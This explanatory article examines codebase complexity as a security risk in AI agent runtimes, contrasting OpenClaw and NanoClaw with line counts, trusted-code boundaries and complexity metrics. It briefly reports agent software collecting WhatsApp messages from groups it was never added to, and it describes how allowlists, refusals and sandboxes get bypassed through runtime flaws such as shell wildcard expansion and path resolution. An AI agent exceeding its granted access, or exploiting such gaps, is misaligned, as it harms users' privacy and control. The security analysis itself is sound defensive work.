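# Rating codebase complexity as a security risk factor for AI agent software

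## What is being rated and why complexity is thought to matter

AI agent software connects a language model to a computer through a program called the agent runtime, so that text from the model can run commands, open files and send messages on a user's behalf. Some developers and auditors rate the complexity of an agent's codebase because they expect complex code to be less secure. Complexity here means how much code there is and how intricately its parts, paths and outside packages connect. *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security* (Alenezi and Zarour, 2020) gives a common definition of complexity as the degree to which a system's design or implementation is difficult to understand and verify. Two open-source agents are near opposite ends of the scale. OpenClaw has several hundred thousand lines of code, and NanoClaw is a far smaller program that one developer wrote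 in reaction to it.

### One request, from message to action

OpenClaw started in November 2025 as a way to reach a coding agent through WhatsApp. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, recalled in the OpenClaw (2026) naming announcement that it was a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". Willison (2026) traced the title line of the README file through the project's change history and found "Warelay" on 24 November, "CLAWDIS" in December and "Clawdbot" only in January 2026. Many accounts nevertheless give Clawdbot as the original name, as *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* does (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). Anthropic objected to the pun on its Claude models, and the project became Moltbot and then, at the end of January, OpenClaw.

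Suppose a user sends OpenClaw a Telegram message asking it to delete last year's invoices from a folder. The source-code analysis by Suwansathit and colleagues and the developers' own documentation page, OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, together give the route from that message to the deletion:

1. An adapter for Telegram receives the message, checks the sender against a list of permitted people, and hands the message to the Gateway, the broker that connects OpenClaw's parts. The Gateway queues it behind any earlier message in the same conversation.
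2. The runtime builds a prompt. It joins the user's message to OpenClaw's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, stored context files and the text of any installed skills, which are instruction files that teach the agent a task and often come from third parties. It then sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns text. If the task needs an action, the text includes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command". The model cannot touch the machine itself, so nothing happens until the runtime parses the reply and selects a tool.
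4. The runtime carries out simple calls, such as reading a file, in its own process. It forwards a shell command to a privileged process on the user's machine, which compares the command with an allowlist, looks up any approval on record, and executes it.
5. The runtime adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. When the model answers without a further tool call, the runtime saves the transcript and sends the answer back through Telegram.

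Most of this is ordinary software, and most of it runs with the user's authority. According to the threat model in OpenClaw's documentation, the assistant can execute arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use the network, and message anyone if it has access to a channel. In the default setup for a single trusted user, commands on the host machine run without an approval prompt, which the developers describe as a deliberate choice for convenience. Other defaults are stricter. OpenClaw's *Security* page states that the Gateway on a regular installation accepts only local connections, and that most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message.

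An AI agent program's codebase is the full set of source files from which developers build it. A dependency is an outside package that the code uses, and it usually has dependencies of its own. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. A security advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability, often with a CVE number, the common public identifier for vulnerabilities.

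An OpenClaw advisory in GitLab's database shows how small such a flaw can be. OpenClaw let users permit a few "safe" commands, such as head and grep, on the assumption that they would process only the text fed to them and open no files. It checked each command as written, but the shell then expanded wildcards and variables such as $HOME into real file names, so a permitted command could read files that the check should have blocked.

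The argument that complexity is a security risk combines three claims that rest on different grounds: more code contains more flaws, reviewers miss flaws more easily in intricate code, and an attacker who exploits a missed flaw in an agent gains the user's privileges.

### More code holds more flaws

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and then chief technology officer of a security company, called complexity the worst enemy of security in *A Plea for Simplicity* (1999). Schneier (2000) argued that all software contains bugs, that the number of bugs rises with complexity, and that some percentage of them will affect security. He added that large systems have to be built from modules, and that security often fails where two modules interact. The allowlist flaw fits that description well, since the checker and the shell each worked as designed but interpreted the command differently.

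Schneier supported the point about interactions with arithmetic. A system with *n* two-position settings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of settings that could interact in unexpected ways, and 2ⁿ configurations in all. Ten settings give 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations, twenty give 190 pairs and about a million configurations, and thirty give 435 pairs and about a billion configurations. A tester can work through 45 pairs, but nobody can work through a billion configurations, any one of which could contain a weakness.

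These figures count opportunities for flaws rather than actual flaws. Most settings in a real program don't interact, and a careful architect can keep them separate, so the number of risky combinations may be a tiny fraction of 2ⁿ. Schneier's essay also gave no measured flaw rates. Its main evidence was the growth of Windows from 3 million lines in version 3.1 to between 35 and 60 million in Windows 2000, along with a prediction that the newest version would have more security bugs than two of its predecessors combined. Later studies did measure flaws, but their results conflict. Alenezi and Zarour's review cites studies that found a link between complexity and vulnerabilities and one at Microsoft that found no significant link.

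The number of flaws matters more in security than in most engineering because an attacker needs only one. Schneier called this the weakest-link property. A permission check with a single usable hole has failed, while a word processor may still be good despite a thousand small bugs.

### Intricate code hides flaws from reviewers

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to information. The first, "economy of mechanism", is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that this is good advice for any part of a system, but explained why it deserves special emphasis for protection mechanisms.

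Users tend to run into ordinary software errors, but they don't notice an error that opens an unwanted path to data, because their normal work doesn't involve trying improper paths. Somebody therefore has to find such an error by inspection, which for Saltzer and Schroeder meant reading the software line by line. They concluded that "a small and simple design is essential" for such reading to succeed.

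For example, a user who permitted grep in the OpenClaw allowlist and used it as intended would have seen correct results every time.

Schneier's 1999 essay reached the same conclusion by considering testing. A functional test confirms that a product does something, but a security product is useful for what it prevents, and a beta tester who sees it working learns little about that. Ordinary use is therefore a poor way to find security flaws, so assurance has to come from analysis, which gets harder with every added option, interface and interaction. Schneier's claim that no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw is too strong, since testers who feed a program hostile input regularly find vulnerabilities.

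A later essay, *Complexity is insecurity* (2009), argues that the number of conditional branches in a program matters less than the number of *rarely taken* branches, because bugs are most likely to survive in code that almost never executes. In an agent runtime, the branches that handle a malformed tool call or an unexpected sender are rarely taken, and an attacker would try them first.

If complexity means "difficult to verify", as Alenezi and Zarour define it, then the claim that complex code is hard to review is true by definition and gives a rater no information. The claim can be tested if the rater measures complexity independently, such as by counting lines or branches, and then checks whether reviewers miss more in code with higher counts.

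Saltzer and Schroeder were also thinking of human readers, and much code review no longer depends on them. Constantin (October 2026) reported in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Anthropic had run its model Claude on 25 open-source projects and that the model had flagged 493 issues. A reviewer that does not tire weakens the argument based on human patience, but not obviously the argument for having less code. The security researcher Halvar Flake responded to the same work by saying that "attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works", where the attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider can get input into a system.

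### In an agent, a missed flaw carries the user's privileges

The argument so far applies to any software. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) add a reason specific to agents. They audited the source code of the agent runtime, which earlier researchers had mostly treated as a black box, and they describe its weaknesses as ordinary software faults, such as a parser that evaluates text it should only read or a permission check that comes after the action it was meant to stop. They argue that these faults differ from the same bugs in other programs because of "the authority behind them". The runtime has access to the shell, the file system and the user's stored credentials, so a missing check opens a direct path from untrusted input to a privileged action.

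They add that the usual safety arguments for agents do not cover this code. Developers align the model, vet the skills and put the shell in a sandbox, but the agent as a whole can still be unsafe even if each component is correct. For example, the parser might strip out the model's refusal, or the runtime might resolve a file path to somewhere outside the sandbox.

Zhang and colleagues also observe that every stage of the runtime executes with the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them. Saltzer and Schroeder applied economy of mechanism specifically to protection mechanisms, which might be a small share of the code in a well-partitioned system. Without partitions, a fault in a chat adapter can do as much harm as a fault in the permission check. The trusted code, meaning all the code that must work correctly for the system to be secure, is then nearly the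 whole program, so the size of the whole program is a reasonable concern. OpenClaw can reduce the exposure by running tool calls inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files, but the code that builds prompts, parses replies and sets up the container still runs outside it.

### Why Gavriel Cohen wrote NanoClaw

NanoClaw came out on 31 January 2026, within days of OpenClaw's final name change. Its author, Gavriel Cohen, had spent about seven years at the website builder Wix and was using OpenClaw to run a marketing agency's sales pipeline. Cohen told Software Engineering Daily's *NanoClaw* (2026) that the agent quickly did the work of an employee. But OpenClaw had also been downloading every message from every WhatsApp group and contact, including groups nobody had added the agent to, and storing them in plain text. Normal use had given no sign of this, and Cohen found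 it only while reading logs to fix an unrelated bug.

Cohen's stated objection to OpenClaw was its size. With half a million lines of code, Cohen told VentureBeat (2026), "nobody's reviewing that". Cohen explained to Koetsier, in *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer*, that companies trust open-source software because they assume many people have read it over many years and would have found any serious problems. In Cohen's account, hundreds of contributors had produced OpenClaw in a matter of weeks, and its creator had been open about not looking closely at the code. If so, companies can't assume that OpenClaw has had this kind of review, whatever the quality of its code.

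The first working NanoClaw had about 500 lines of code. It could be that small partly because it leaves the central work to Anthropic's Agent SDK, which runs the loop in which the model reads a prompt, calls tools, receives results and repeats (Anthropic, *How the agent loop works*). NanoClaw has since grown, and its website now lists about 29,300 lines, against 434,453 for OpenClaw. In February, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw but found NanoClaw interesting because its core, then around 4,000 lines, would fit in one person's head (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*).

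A small codebase is easier to review, but its size is not evidence that anyone has reviewed it. Cohen told Koetsier that NanoClaw began as a weekend of "vibe coding", in which a programmer lets an AI model write the code and judges it mainly by whether it works. A low complexity rating for NanoClaw would mean that a security team could read its code in reasonable time, but a user would have to find out separately whether one had.

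### Likelihood, known flaws and damage

NanoClaw also differs from OpenClaw in how it isolates agents, which has little to do with size. A host process receives each chat message and writes it to a small database file, the inbox. A loop inside a container picks up the message, passes it to the agent, and writes the answer to a second file, the outbox. The host process then sends the answer to the right chat. The agent can act freely within the container but cannot reach the host machine or other agents. Passwords and keys stay outside the container, in a proxy that adds them to outgoing requests and can hold an action, such as sending an email, until the user approves it. These restrictions limit what Cohen calls the "blast radius".

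A complexity rating estimates how likely a codebase is to contain undiscovered flaws and how hard they would be to find, not how much damage they could do. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed damage with a separate principle, least privilege, under which every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires. Limiting damage can make a codebase more complex. Cohen told Koetsier that adding containers took NanoClaw from about 500 lines to about 1,500, so the change that did most to limit the harm from a flaw also tripled the code in which a flaw could occur. Combining both measures into one number would hide this trade-off. Least privilege can also make auditing easier, because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, when fewer programs hold a privilege, an auditor investigating its misuse has fewer programs to read.

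A list of known flaws also differs from a measure of complexity. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The number was high in large part because OpenClaw had suddenly become famous. An obscure agent with worse code might have no advisories because nobody has looked for flaws. Patching a flaw also removes it from the list of open problems but leaves the code about as complex as before, or slightly more so. Advisories are useful for checking whether complexity measures predict anything, but they are a poor substitute for those measures in a new project with no record.

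Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "do not represent absolute rules" and serve best as warnings. They saw a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design carefully. A high complexity rating should be treated in about the same way.

To rate a codebase's complexity, a rater decides which files and packages to count, then measures their size and how intricate the logic, dependency tree and architecture are. Records of past vulnerabilities help the rater decide how much weight to give each measurement. The rater then tests directly how hard the code is to audit, by having people or tools search it for flaws, and combines the results into a rating.

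## Deciding what to count and measuring size

Published figures for the size of OpenClaw range from about 400,000 lines to almost a million, and most come without an explanation of what was counted. Size is the easiest complexity measurement to take, but the result depends heavily on which files the rater includes. To get a usable number, a rater chooses one version of the software, lists its parts, marks which parts are trusted code, and chooses a counting tool. The rater also records how the count treats tests, generated files, plugins, configuration and prompts.

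### Fixing a version and listing the parts

Agent projects change so quickly that a size count is of little use without a version. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) reported that ZeroClaw, a Rust agent framework with 129,040 lines in 192 files, had grown 3.4-fold in seven days. Willison (2026) noted that OpenClaw reached 10,000 commits, or recorded changes, from 600 contributors in less than three months. The rater should record a release number or a commit identifier, which labels one exact state of the code. Zhang and colleagues, for example, specified that they scanned OpenClaw at commit 4752e9a6, dated 5 June 2026.

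Their audit also provides a starting list of parts for any agent runtime: the code that builds prompts, parses replies, runs tools, loads skills, stores memories, makes network requests and checks permissions. The rater then adds the chat adapters, any graphical interface, and the underlying software, such as the language interpreter, the container software and the operating system.

The rater counts a part of the system as trusted if a fault in it could break a security rule the system is supposed to keep. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for an agent runtime, gives an unusually complete list of trusted parts. It includes the runtime's managers, the person who approves actions, the Python interpreter, the storage backend and the host operating system. If the user turns on the bundled graphical interface, the list also includes that interface and its whole dependency supply chain, because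 they can reach the operator's controls. The list excludes skills, generated code and the model's output because the design never relies on them to enforce a rule.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) also leaves the language model outside the trusted code, provided that the model's output must pass through enforcement code before it can have any effect. OpenClaw's default setup for a single trusted user hardly meets that condition, because shell commands run without an approval prompt. Security then depends partly on the model's own judgement, which a line count can't include, so the rater can only record which model the agent uses.

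A folder named "core" may not contain all of an agent's trusted code. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that moving functions out of an agent's core improves security only if the moved parts lose privileges and the core controls what they can request. Otherwise, the move only relocates the complexity. In all four agents they tested, including OpenClaw, file access checks ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. The input-processing code in those agents is therefore trusted too, whichever folder it is in.

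*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) is a good model for reporting code size. In that project, AI agents built programs that check the answers of automated reasoning tools. The paper counts 44,653 lines of the proof language Isabelle, 87,245 lines of Rust, 7,545 lines of Standard ML that the agents wrote, 21,529 lines of Standard ML that a code generator produced, and 18,929 lines of untrusted Python tooling. It separately lists what users still have to trust, mainly compilers, proof-checking kernels, a few parsers and the specifications. A single total of about 180,000 lines would show almost nothing about how much code the system's safety depends on.

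### Counting rules

Counting tools such as scc, cloc and tokei separate code from comments and blank lines. Choosing total lines or code lines moderately affects the measured size. For one large project in TypeScript and Python, Open Hub lists 2,852,287 total lines, of which 2,324,966 (81.5%) are code.

*CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, defines its line counts precisely enough to copy. "Raw" lines are all physical lines in the source files. "Logical" lines exclude blanks, comments, and the folders where projects keep outside packages and build output. "Auto-generated" lines are the logical lines in machine-written files, which *CIDR* identifies by folder, file name, or a marker in the first five lines. Other writers use "logical lines" to mean program statements, so a rater should give the definition as well as the term.

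The rules about whole categories of files usually matter more than the rule about blank lines:

- **Tests:** Report them separately. They don't normally run on the user's machine, and a project shouldn't get a worse rating for testing more.
- **Generated files:** Report them separately too. If they run, their flaws matter, but a reviewer may do better to read the generator.
- **Plugins:** Count the core, then the core plus the plugins in the installation under review.
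- **Configuration:** Count the files, and if possible the settings in them, apart from code.
- **Prompt files:** List them, but leave them out of the trusted code. Pirch and colleagues explain that the Markdown files that give an agent its identity and instructions only guide the model, so later text can override any security advice in them. Scripts that come bundled with a skill are code, and the rater should count them as such.

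Plugins need the most care because both projects have been moving features out of their cores. In spring 2026, after two troubled releases, OpenClaw's developers announced that they were making the core smaller and moving optional parts to ClawHub, the project's marketplace. According to a later OpenClaw post, the Slack, Matrix and WhatsApp integrations had left the core's dependency path by release 2026.5.12. Such a move lowers a count of the core, but a user who needs Slack still installs and runs the Slack code. NanoClaw adds features through skills that a coding agent merges into the user's own copy, so a count of the public repository understates the code in a working installation.

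Cohen (2026), in *Don't trust AI agents*, argues that everything OpenClaw ships should be counted because unused integrations are still loaded and an attacker can still reach them. Disabled plugins belong in the count if the rater finds that they load in the chosen version. Otherwise, including them overstates the code at risk.

Configuration counts are just as sensitive to definitions. NanoClaw's website lists 53 "manual config files" for OpenClaw and none for NanoClaw. The documentation of a variant called NanoClaw Pro explains that this is partly because users change the program's behaviour by editing its code, so some choices count as code instead of configuration. Cohen's post also describes a JSON file where NanoClaw lists the folders that a user may expose to the agent. That file affects security directly, whether or not it counts as "manual".

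Even a single study can give very different sizes for one program. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven agents, describes Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program, as doing everything an agent needs in roughly 100 lines, and elsewhere puts its main source tree at about 5,000. The first figure fairly describes the working core, and the second the project. A rater who compared the core of one agent with the whole source tree of another could be wrong by a factor of fifty.

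### What the published counts of OpenClaw cover

The most precise figures for OpenClaw, 3,680 runtime TypeScript files and 434,453 lines, come from a comparison table on the website of its rival NanoClaw. The table doesn't include a counting rule, a version or a date. The company behind NanoClaw has an interest in the result, since it has raised $12 million and sells the product partly on this comparison.

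The count by Barbaste and colleagues is the best independent check. They placed the main source tree of OpenClaw's release v2026.6.11 in a class of roughly 500,000 lines or more. They warn that their sizes are approximate and advise against comparing them across languages or counting conventions, so their work confirms the order of magnitude but not the six-digit figure. In *How OpenClaw Scaled to 1M Lines Of Vibe Code In 3 Months*, Brakalo, another outside developer, reported almost a million lines at about 16,000 commits, also without giving a counting rule.

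| Source | What the count covers | OpenClaw's size |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, February 2026 | Codebase, no rule given | About 400,000 lines |
| NanoClaw's website, undated | Runtime TypeScript | 3,680 files, 434,453 lines |
| Brakalo, undated | Codebase, no rule given | Almost 1,000,000 lines |
| OpenClaw, release 2026.5.28 | Files in the published package | 9,082 files |
| Zhang and colleagues, 5 June 2026 | JavaScript and TypeScript files in the repository | 16,433 files |
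| Barbaste and colleagues, release v2026.6.11 | Main source tree | Roughly 500,000 lines or more |

The OpenClaw file counts on NanoClaw's website and in the June audit differ by a factor of more than four. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in coverage. The audit counted the whole repository, including JavaScript and test files. Zhang and colleagues excluded test files only when they sampled the scanner's findings. OpenClaw's growth between the two counts must account for some of the rest, but nobody can calculate how much without a date for the website's figure.

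The runtime files average 118 lines. If all 16,433 files in the repository had the same average, they would total about 1.9 million lines. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that a careful rater could defend totals for OpenClaw that differ fourfold.

A package's file count can change a lot while its complexity barely changes. OpenClaw's developers cut the number of published files by 27%, or about 3,400 files, between releases 2026.5.27 and 2026.5.28. They attribute the drop to leaving out an internal copy of type declarations, which describe code to other programs but do not run. A rater who counted files would have recorded a large improvement in complexity, although a reviewer of the running program would have had about as much to read as before.

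### How NanoClaw grew

When NanoClaw came out on 31 January 2026, its selling point was a core of about 500 lines. VentureBeat compared that with OpenClaw's nearly 400,000 lines, a ratio of 800 to 1. But the 500 lines covered only the core, and by Cohen's own account, adding containers had brought the program to about 1,500 lines.

By 21 February, Andrej Karpathy had quickly read the code and put the core engine at about 4,000 lines, as Willison recorded. A week later, Cohen gave a figure of about 3,000 lines. At the end of March, a summary titled *NanoClaw Runs Claude in Isolated Containers for WhatsApp and Telegram* listed 15 source files and about 3,900 lines. In late 2026, the website lists 200 files and about 29,300 lines.

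The count rose about 7.5-fold between March and late 2026. Some of the increase may come from a broader counting rule, but the program also does more. It now supports several model providers and many chat services, and it keeps a central database of users and roles. In February, Cohen wrote that the core was getting smaller over time and that the project accepted only bug fixes, security fixes and simplifications. A rater who relied on that description, or on the launch figure, would now badly underestimate the program's size.

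OpenClaw is still about 15 times larger than NanoClaw by the website's own numbers, down from 111 times in March. The current ratio is hard to trust because the website seems to compare a recent version of NanoClaw with a version of OpenClaw from the spring, when the March summary already listed OpenClaw at "434k+" lines. An up-to-date count would probably show a larger ratio.

In February, Cohen wrote that a competent developer could review all of NanoClaw's code, then about 3,000 lines, in an afternoon. The codebase has since grown to 29,300 lines, but the website still gives "an afternoon" as the time needed to understand it. If an afternoon is four hours, the required reading speed has risen from 750 lines an hour to more than 7,300, or about two lines every second. A developer might learn the program's general design at that speed but could not check it for security flaws.

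nanobot, another small agent, handles this better by publishing the script that counts its core, so that anyone can repeat the measurement. The script gave 3,536 lines when nanobot's latest listed release was from 13 February 2026, and nanobot's page showed 3,935 about two weeks later. By May, Pirch and colleagues described the core loop as less than 6,000 lines. Its growth is visible because the rule is public.

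### The software underneath

NanoClaw relies on Anthropic's Agent SDK for much of its work, including session management and memory compression. Cohen called the SDK "the wrapper around Claude Code", Anthropic's coding agent. The size of Claude Code became public by accident in March 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the full source, with nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines.

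Claude Code is therefore about as large as OpenClaw, and other agents are larger. Barbaste and colleagues put six of their eleven systems at roughly 500,000 lines or more, including OpenAI's Codex at about 1.1 million. Much of that code has little to do with the agent's central loop. In OpenCode, another coding agent, about three-fifths of the non-test code is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and other client software.

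Whether the Agent SDK counts towards NanoClaw's size decides which of the two agents is bigger:

| Boundary | OpenClaw | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the project's own runtime code | 434,453 lines | About 29,300 lines |
| Wider: plus the agent program that it runs | 434,453 lines, plus any outside agent it calls | About 529,000 lines with Claude Code, or 1.13 million with Codex |
| Widest: plus interpreter, container software and operating system | The wider figure plus these layers | The wider figure plus these layers |

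OpenClaw is about 15 times larger than NanoClaw under the narrow boundary, but NanoClaw with Claude Code is about 22% larger than OpenClaw under the wider one. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to NanoClaw because it counts all of Claude Code, including interface code that NanoClaw may never run, but none of OpenClaw's outside packages. Barbaste and colleagues note that OpenClaw also passes coding tasks to separate coding agents through plugins, and a rater would have to count those agents for any user who turns them on.

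The two agents are almost the same size under the widest boundary. If, for illustration, the shared layers came to ten million lines, the totals would differ by less than 1%. These totals correctly measure how much software has to work, but they are useless for choosing between the agents, since both need an operating system.

The boundary of the trusted code should depend on the security rule. Suppose the rule is that the agent must not read files on the host machine outside the folders it was given. NanoClaw runs Claude Code inside a container, so Claude Code could misbehave badly without breaking this rule. The trusted code is NanoClaw's host process, the container software and the operating system. If the rule is that the agent must not damage the files inside those folders, Claude Code is also trusted code, because it runs the tools that change them. If the rule is that passwords must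 stay secret, the trusted code also includes the Agent Vault, NanoClaw's credential proxy. In OpenClaw's default setup, most of the runtime is trusted code under all three rules, because its parts share the same privileges.

Raters can reasonably use the narrow count as the main figure and report the agent program's size separately beside it. Without that second figure, developers could improve a rating by moving code into a package that someone else publishes. Raters can list the lower layers by name and version without counting their lines of code. The list matters because these layers differ between installations. For instance, Docker (2026) announced in March that NanoClaw could also run in its sandboxes, which use small virtual machines and so put different software beneath the agent.

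### Size relative to review capacity

Programmers have long objected to using line counts to measure anything important. A line count treats a long table of permitted commands the same as deeply nested conditions, and it makes dense code look better than clear code. It can also penalize security work. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in production agents serves safety, user experience and extensibility, so an agent may be large partly because its developers added checks that a smaller one lacks.

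Cohen acknowledges that people trust some large programs, such as Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Chromium has more than 35 million lines of code, about 80 times the number NanoClaw's website gives for OpenClaw, but people rely on it because they trust Google's review process. Cohen argues that OpenClaw has neither a review process like Google's nor a codebase small enough for outsiders to read.

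The reply is persuasive up to a point. If Chromium is acceptable at 35 million lines, the rater should measure the amount of code relative to the people and tools available to check it, rather than size alone. Cohen's statement that nobody has reviewed OpenClaw's 400,000 lines was also a competitor's claim, and it is now out of date. Researchers have since read large parts of the code and filed hundreds of advisories, although this was not a complete review.

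The rate of change is a better indicator of reviewers' workload. Ten thousand commits in under three months is more than 100 a day. OpenClaw's notes for release 2026.8.1 list 6,016 maintenance changes, and maintenance is only one category. At ten minutes each, checking those changes would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one full-time reviewer. That would be feasible for a large team with good tools but not for a few volunteers. Alongside the line count, the rater should record how many changes each release contains, how many people are qualified to approve them, and whether the project requires a second person to do so.

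## Measuring how intricate the logic is

In the 1970s, some companies tried to keep software manageable by limiting the length of each module. IBM's limit was 50 lines. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) pointed out that 50 lines could hold 25 IF statements in a row, which would allow about 33.5 million paths from start to finish. Testers would probably try only a small percentage of them. McCabe, who worked at the US National Security Agency, proposed limiting the number of decisions instead. His measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the linearly independent paths through a piece of code. Many tools still report it, and several later measures are meant to correct its weaknesses.

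### Counting the paths through a permission check

To calculate cyclomatic complexity, a tool turns a function into a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. The formula is:

V(G) = E − N + 2P

E is the number of edges, N is the number of nodes, and P is the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. For several functions together, the formula gives the sum of their individual scores.

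The following simplified function decides whether an agent may run a tool. It is meant to refuse all requests from unknown senders, allow work inside the agent's workspace folder without approval, and require approval for everything else. Shell commands always need approval, because a command that starts in the workspace can reach the rest of the machine.

```
mayRun(sender, tool, path):
    if sender is unknown:
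        return DENY
    ask = true
    if tool is "shell":
        ask = true
    if path is inside the workspace:
        ask = false
    if ask:
        return ASK_USER
    return ALLOW
```

Its graph has ten nodes:

```
[1] unknown sender? --- yes --> [2] return DENY ---------+
      | no                                               |
[3] shell? ------------ yes --> [4] ask = true           |
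      | no                        |                      |
      +<--------------------------+                      |
[5] inside workspace? - yes --> [6] ask = false          |
      | no                        |                      |
      +<--------------------------+                      |
[7] ask? -------------- yes --> [8] return ASK_USER -----+
      | no                                               |
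[9] return ALLOW --------------------------------> [10] exit
```

There are 13 edges, so V(G) = 13 − 10 + 2 = 5. McCabe also proved that counting the decisions and adding one gives the same result. This function has four decisions, so V(G) is again 5. McCabe counted each condition in a compound test separately, so "if A and B" adds two.

The number of complete paths is higher. An unknown sender can take only one path, but a known sender faces three two-way decisions, which allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. That makes nine in total. Only five of the nine can actually happen, because the decision at node 7 depends on what the earlier nodes did to `ask`:

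| Sender | Tool | Path | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | File editor | Outside | Ask | Yes |
| Known | Shell | Outside | Ask | Yes |
| Known | File editor | Inside | Allow | Yes |
| Unknown | File editor | Outside | Deny | Yes |
| Known | Shell | Inside | Allow | No |

Together, the cases in the first four rows execute every line and take every branch both ways, and all four results are correct. The fifth row shows a security flaw, since the agent can run any shell command without approval as long as it starts in the workspace.

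Paths are linearly independent if none of them can be made by adding and subtracting the edges of the others. The edges of the flawed path equal those of the second row plus the third row minus the first, so a tester who wants only independent paths has no reason to try it.

V(G) is 5, but only four independent paths can run, which is a clue to the flaw. McCabe took such a shortfall to mean that either testing is incomplete or the program could be simplified, for example by removing a decision. Here the shell check is useless because it sets `ask` to true when it is already true, and the workspace check then overrides it. Swapping the two checks fixes the flaw and leaves V(G) at 5.

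Each two-way branch adds one to V(G) but doubles the number of paths through the program when the branches follow one another, so ten of them in a row give a V(G) of 11 but 1,024 paths. McCabe considered counting all paths but found it impractical, partly because a program with a loop can have infinitely many.

### Nesting, vocabulary and coupling

Cyclomatic complexity is the same whether decisions come one after another or are nested. Nesting depth, the number of control structures around a statement, distinguishes the two. A deeply nested line runs only if every surrounding condition holds, so a reader has to keep them all in mind. But `mayRun` has a maximum depth of one and still contains a flaw, because its decisions interact through a variable.

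Cognitive complexity combines decisions and nesting. Campbell (2021), in *Cognitive Complexity*, set out the rules for SonarSource, a company that makes code analysis tools:

- Each loop, condition or error handler adds one point, plus one for every level of nesting around it.
- An "else" adds one point with no nesting penalty.
- A switch statement, which chooses among listed cases, adds one point however many cases it has, plus any nesting penalty.
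- A run of the same logical operator adds one point, and each change of operator adds another.
- Recursion, where a function calls itself, adds a point, but an early return does not.

Under these rules, `mayRun` scores 4. If the same four decisions were nested, they would score 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, while V(G) would still be 5. Campbell compares two functions that each have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One sums prime numbers with nested loops and scores 7, and the other uses a switch to turn numbers into words and scores 1.

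The low score for a switch suits readability better than security. A switch that assigns permissions to 40 tools is easy to read, but a mistake in any one case could create a vulnerability. Cyclomatic complexity counts those cases, so a rater should report both measures.

Evidence is mixed on whether the scores match how hard people find the code. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) combined data from earlier experiments and found that the measure correlated with the time developers took to understand code and with their ratings of its difficulty. *Cognitive-Driven Development Helps Software Teams to Keep Code Units Under the Limit!* (2022) describes a brain-imaging study of 19 people in which line counts and McCabe's measure predicted mental load well. But *NRevisit* (2025), which proposes a measure based on eye movements, cites studies in which structural scores often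 did not reflect the difficulty programmers had.

Halstead volume, named after the computer scientist Maurice Halstead, measures vocabulary instead of branches. It treats code as a string of operators, such as "if" and "==", and operands, such as variables and values. The formula is V = N × log₂ n, where N is now the total number of operators and operands and n is the number of distinct ones. The line `if tool == "shell"` has two operators and two operands, all different, so its volume is 4 × log₂ 4 = 8. Volume picks up dense calculations that have no branches, but it ignores order, so swapping the two checks in `mayRun` doesn't change it.

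Coupling is how much one part of a program relies on the details of others. When coupling is high, a reviewer has to read more files to understand one. Watson and McCabe (1996), in *Structured Testing*, describe the ideal module as self-contained, interacting with other modules only by using them as subroutines. A simple measure of a module's coupling is the number of modules it calls plus the number that call it. But this count misses links that run through shared data. For example, NanoClaw's host process and its containers never call each other, but both depend on the format of the inbox and outbox files they share.

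### How intricate flow hides a flaw

A reviewer who wants to know what `mayRun` does at node 7 has to remember the outcomes of two earlier checks. If ten checks could change `ask`, the reviewer would have to remember ten. Watson and McCabe relate this to the finding that people can mentally handle only seven objects at once, give or take two.

Working memory seems to matter most when a flaw is spread across several places. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes a controlled experiment in which reviewers' working memory correlated with how well they found such "delocalized" defects, but only weakly with how well they found other kinds. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports the same correlation and evidence that people review larger and more complex changes less well. The flaw in `mayRun` is a small delocalized defect, since each check looks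 reasonable on its own.

AI agents also do more work when they review difficult code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 code changes written by AI agents. When the code was harder, reviewing agents reread it more often, fetched more surrounding code, and used more tokens, the units of text that models process. The study does not call this cognitive load, because it could not show that limited memory was the cause.

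Testing has a similar problem with combinations. Watson and McCabe recommend starting with a typical path and then changing one decision at a time. For ten successive branches, a tester could run one test with every answer "no" and ten more with a single "yes" each, making 11 independent tests. A flaw that appears only when two particular answers are both "yes" would be on 256 of the 1,024 paths, but none of the 11 tests would trigger it. McCabe warned that V(G) is only the minimum number of paths to test.

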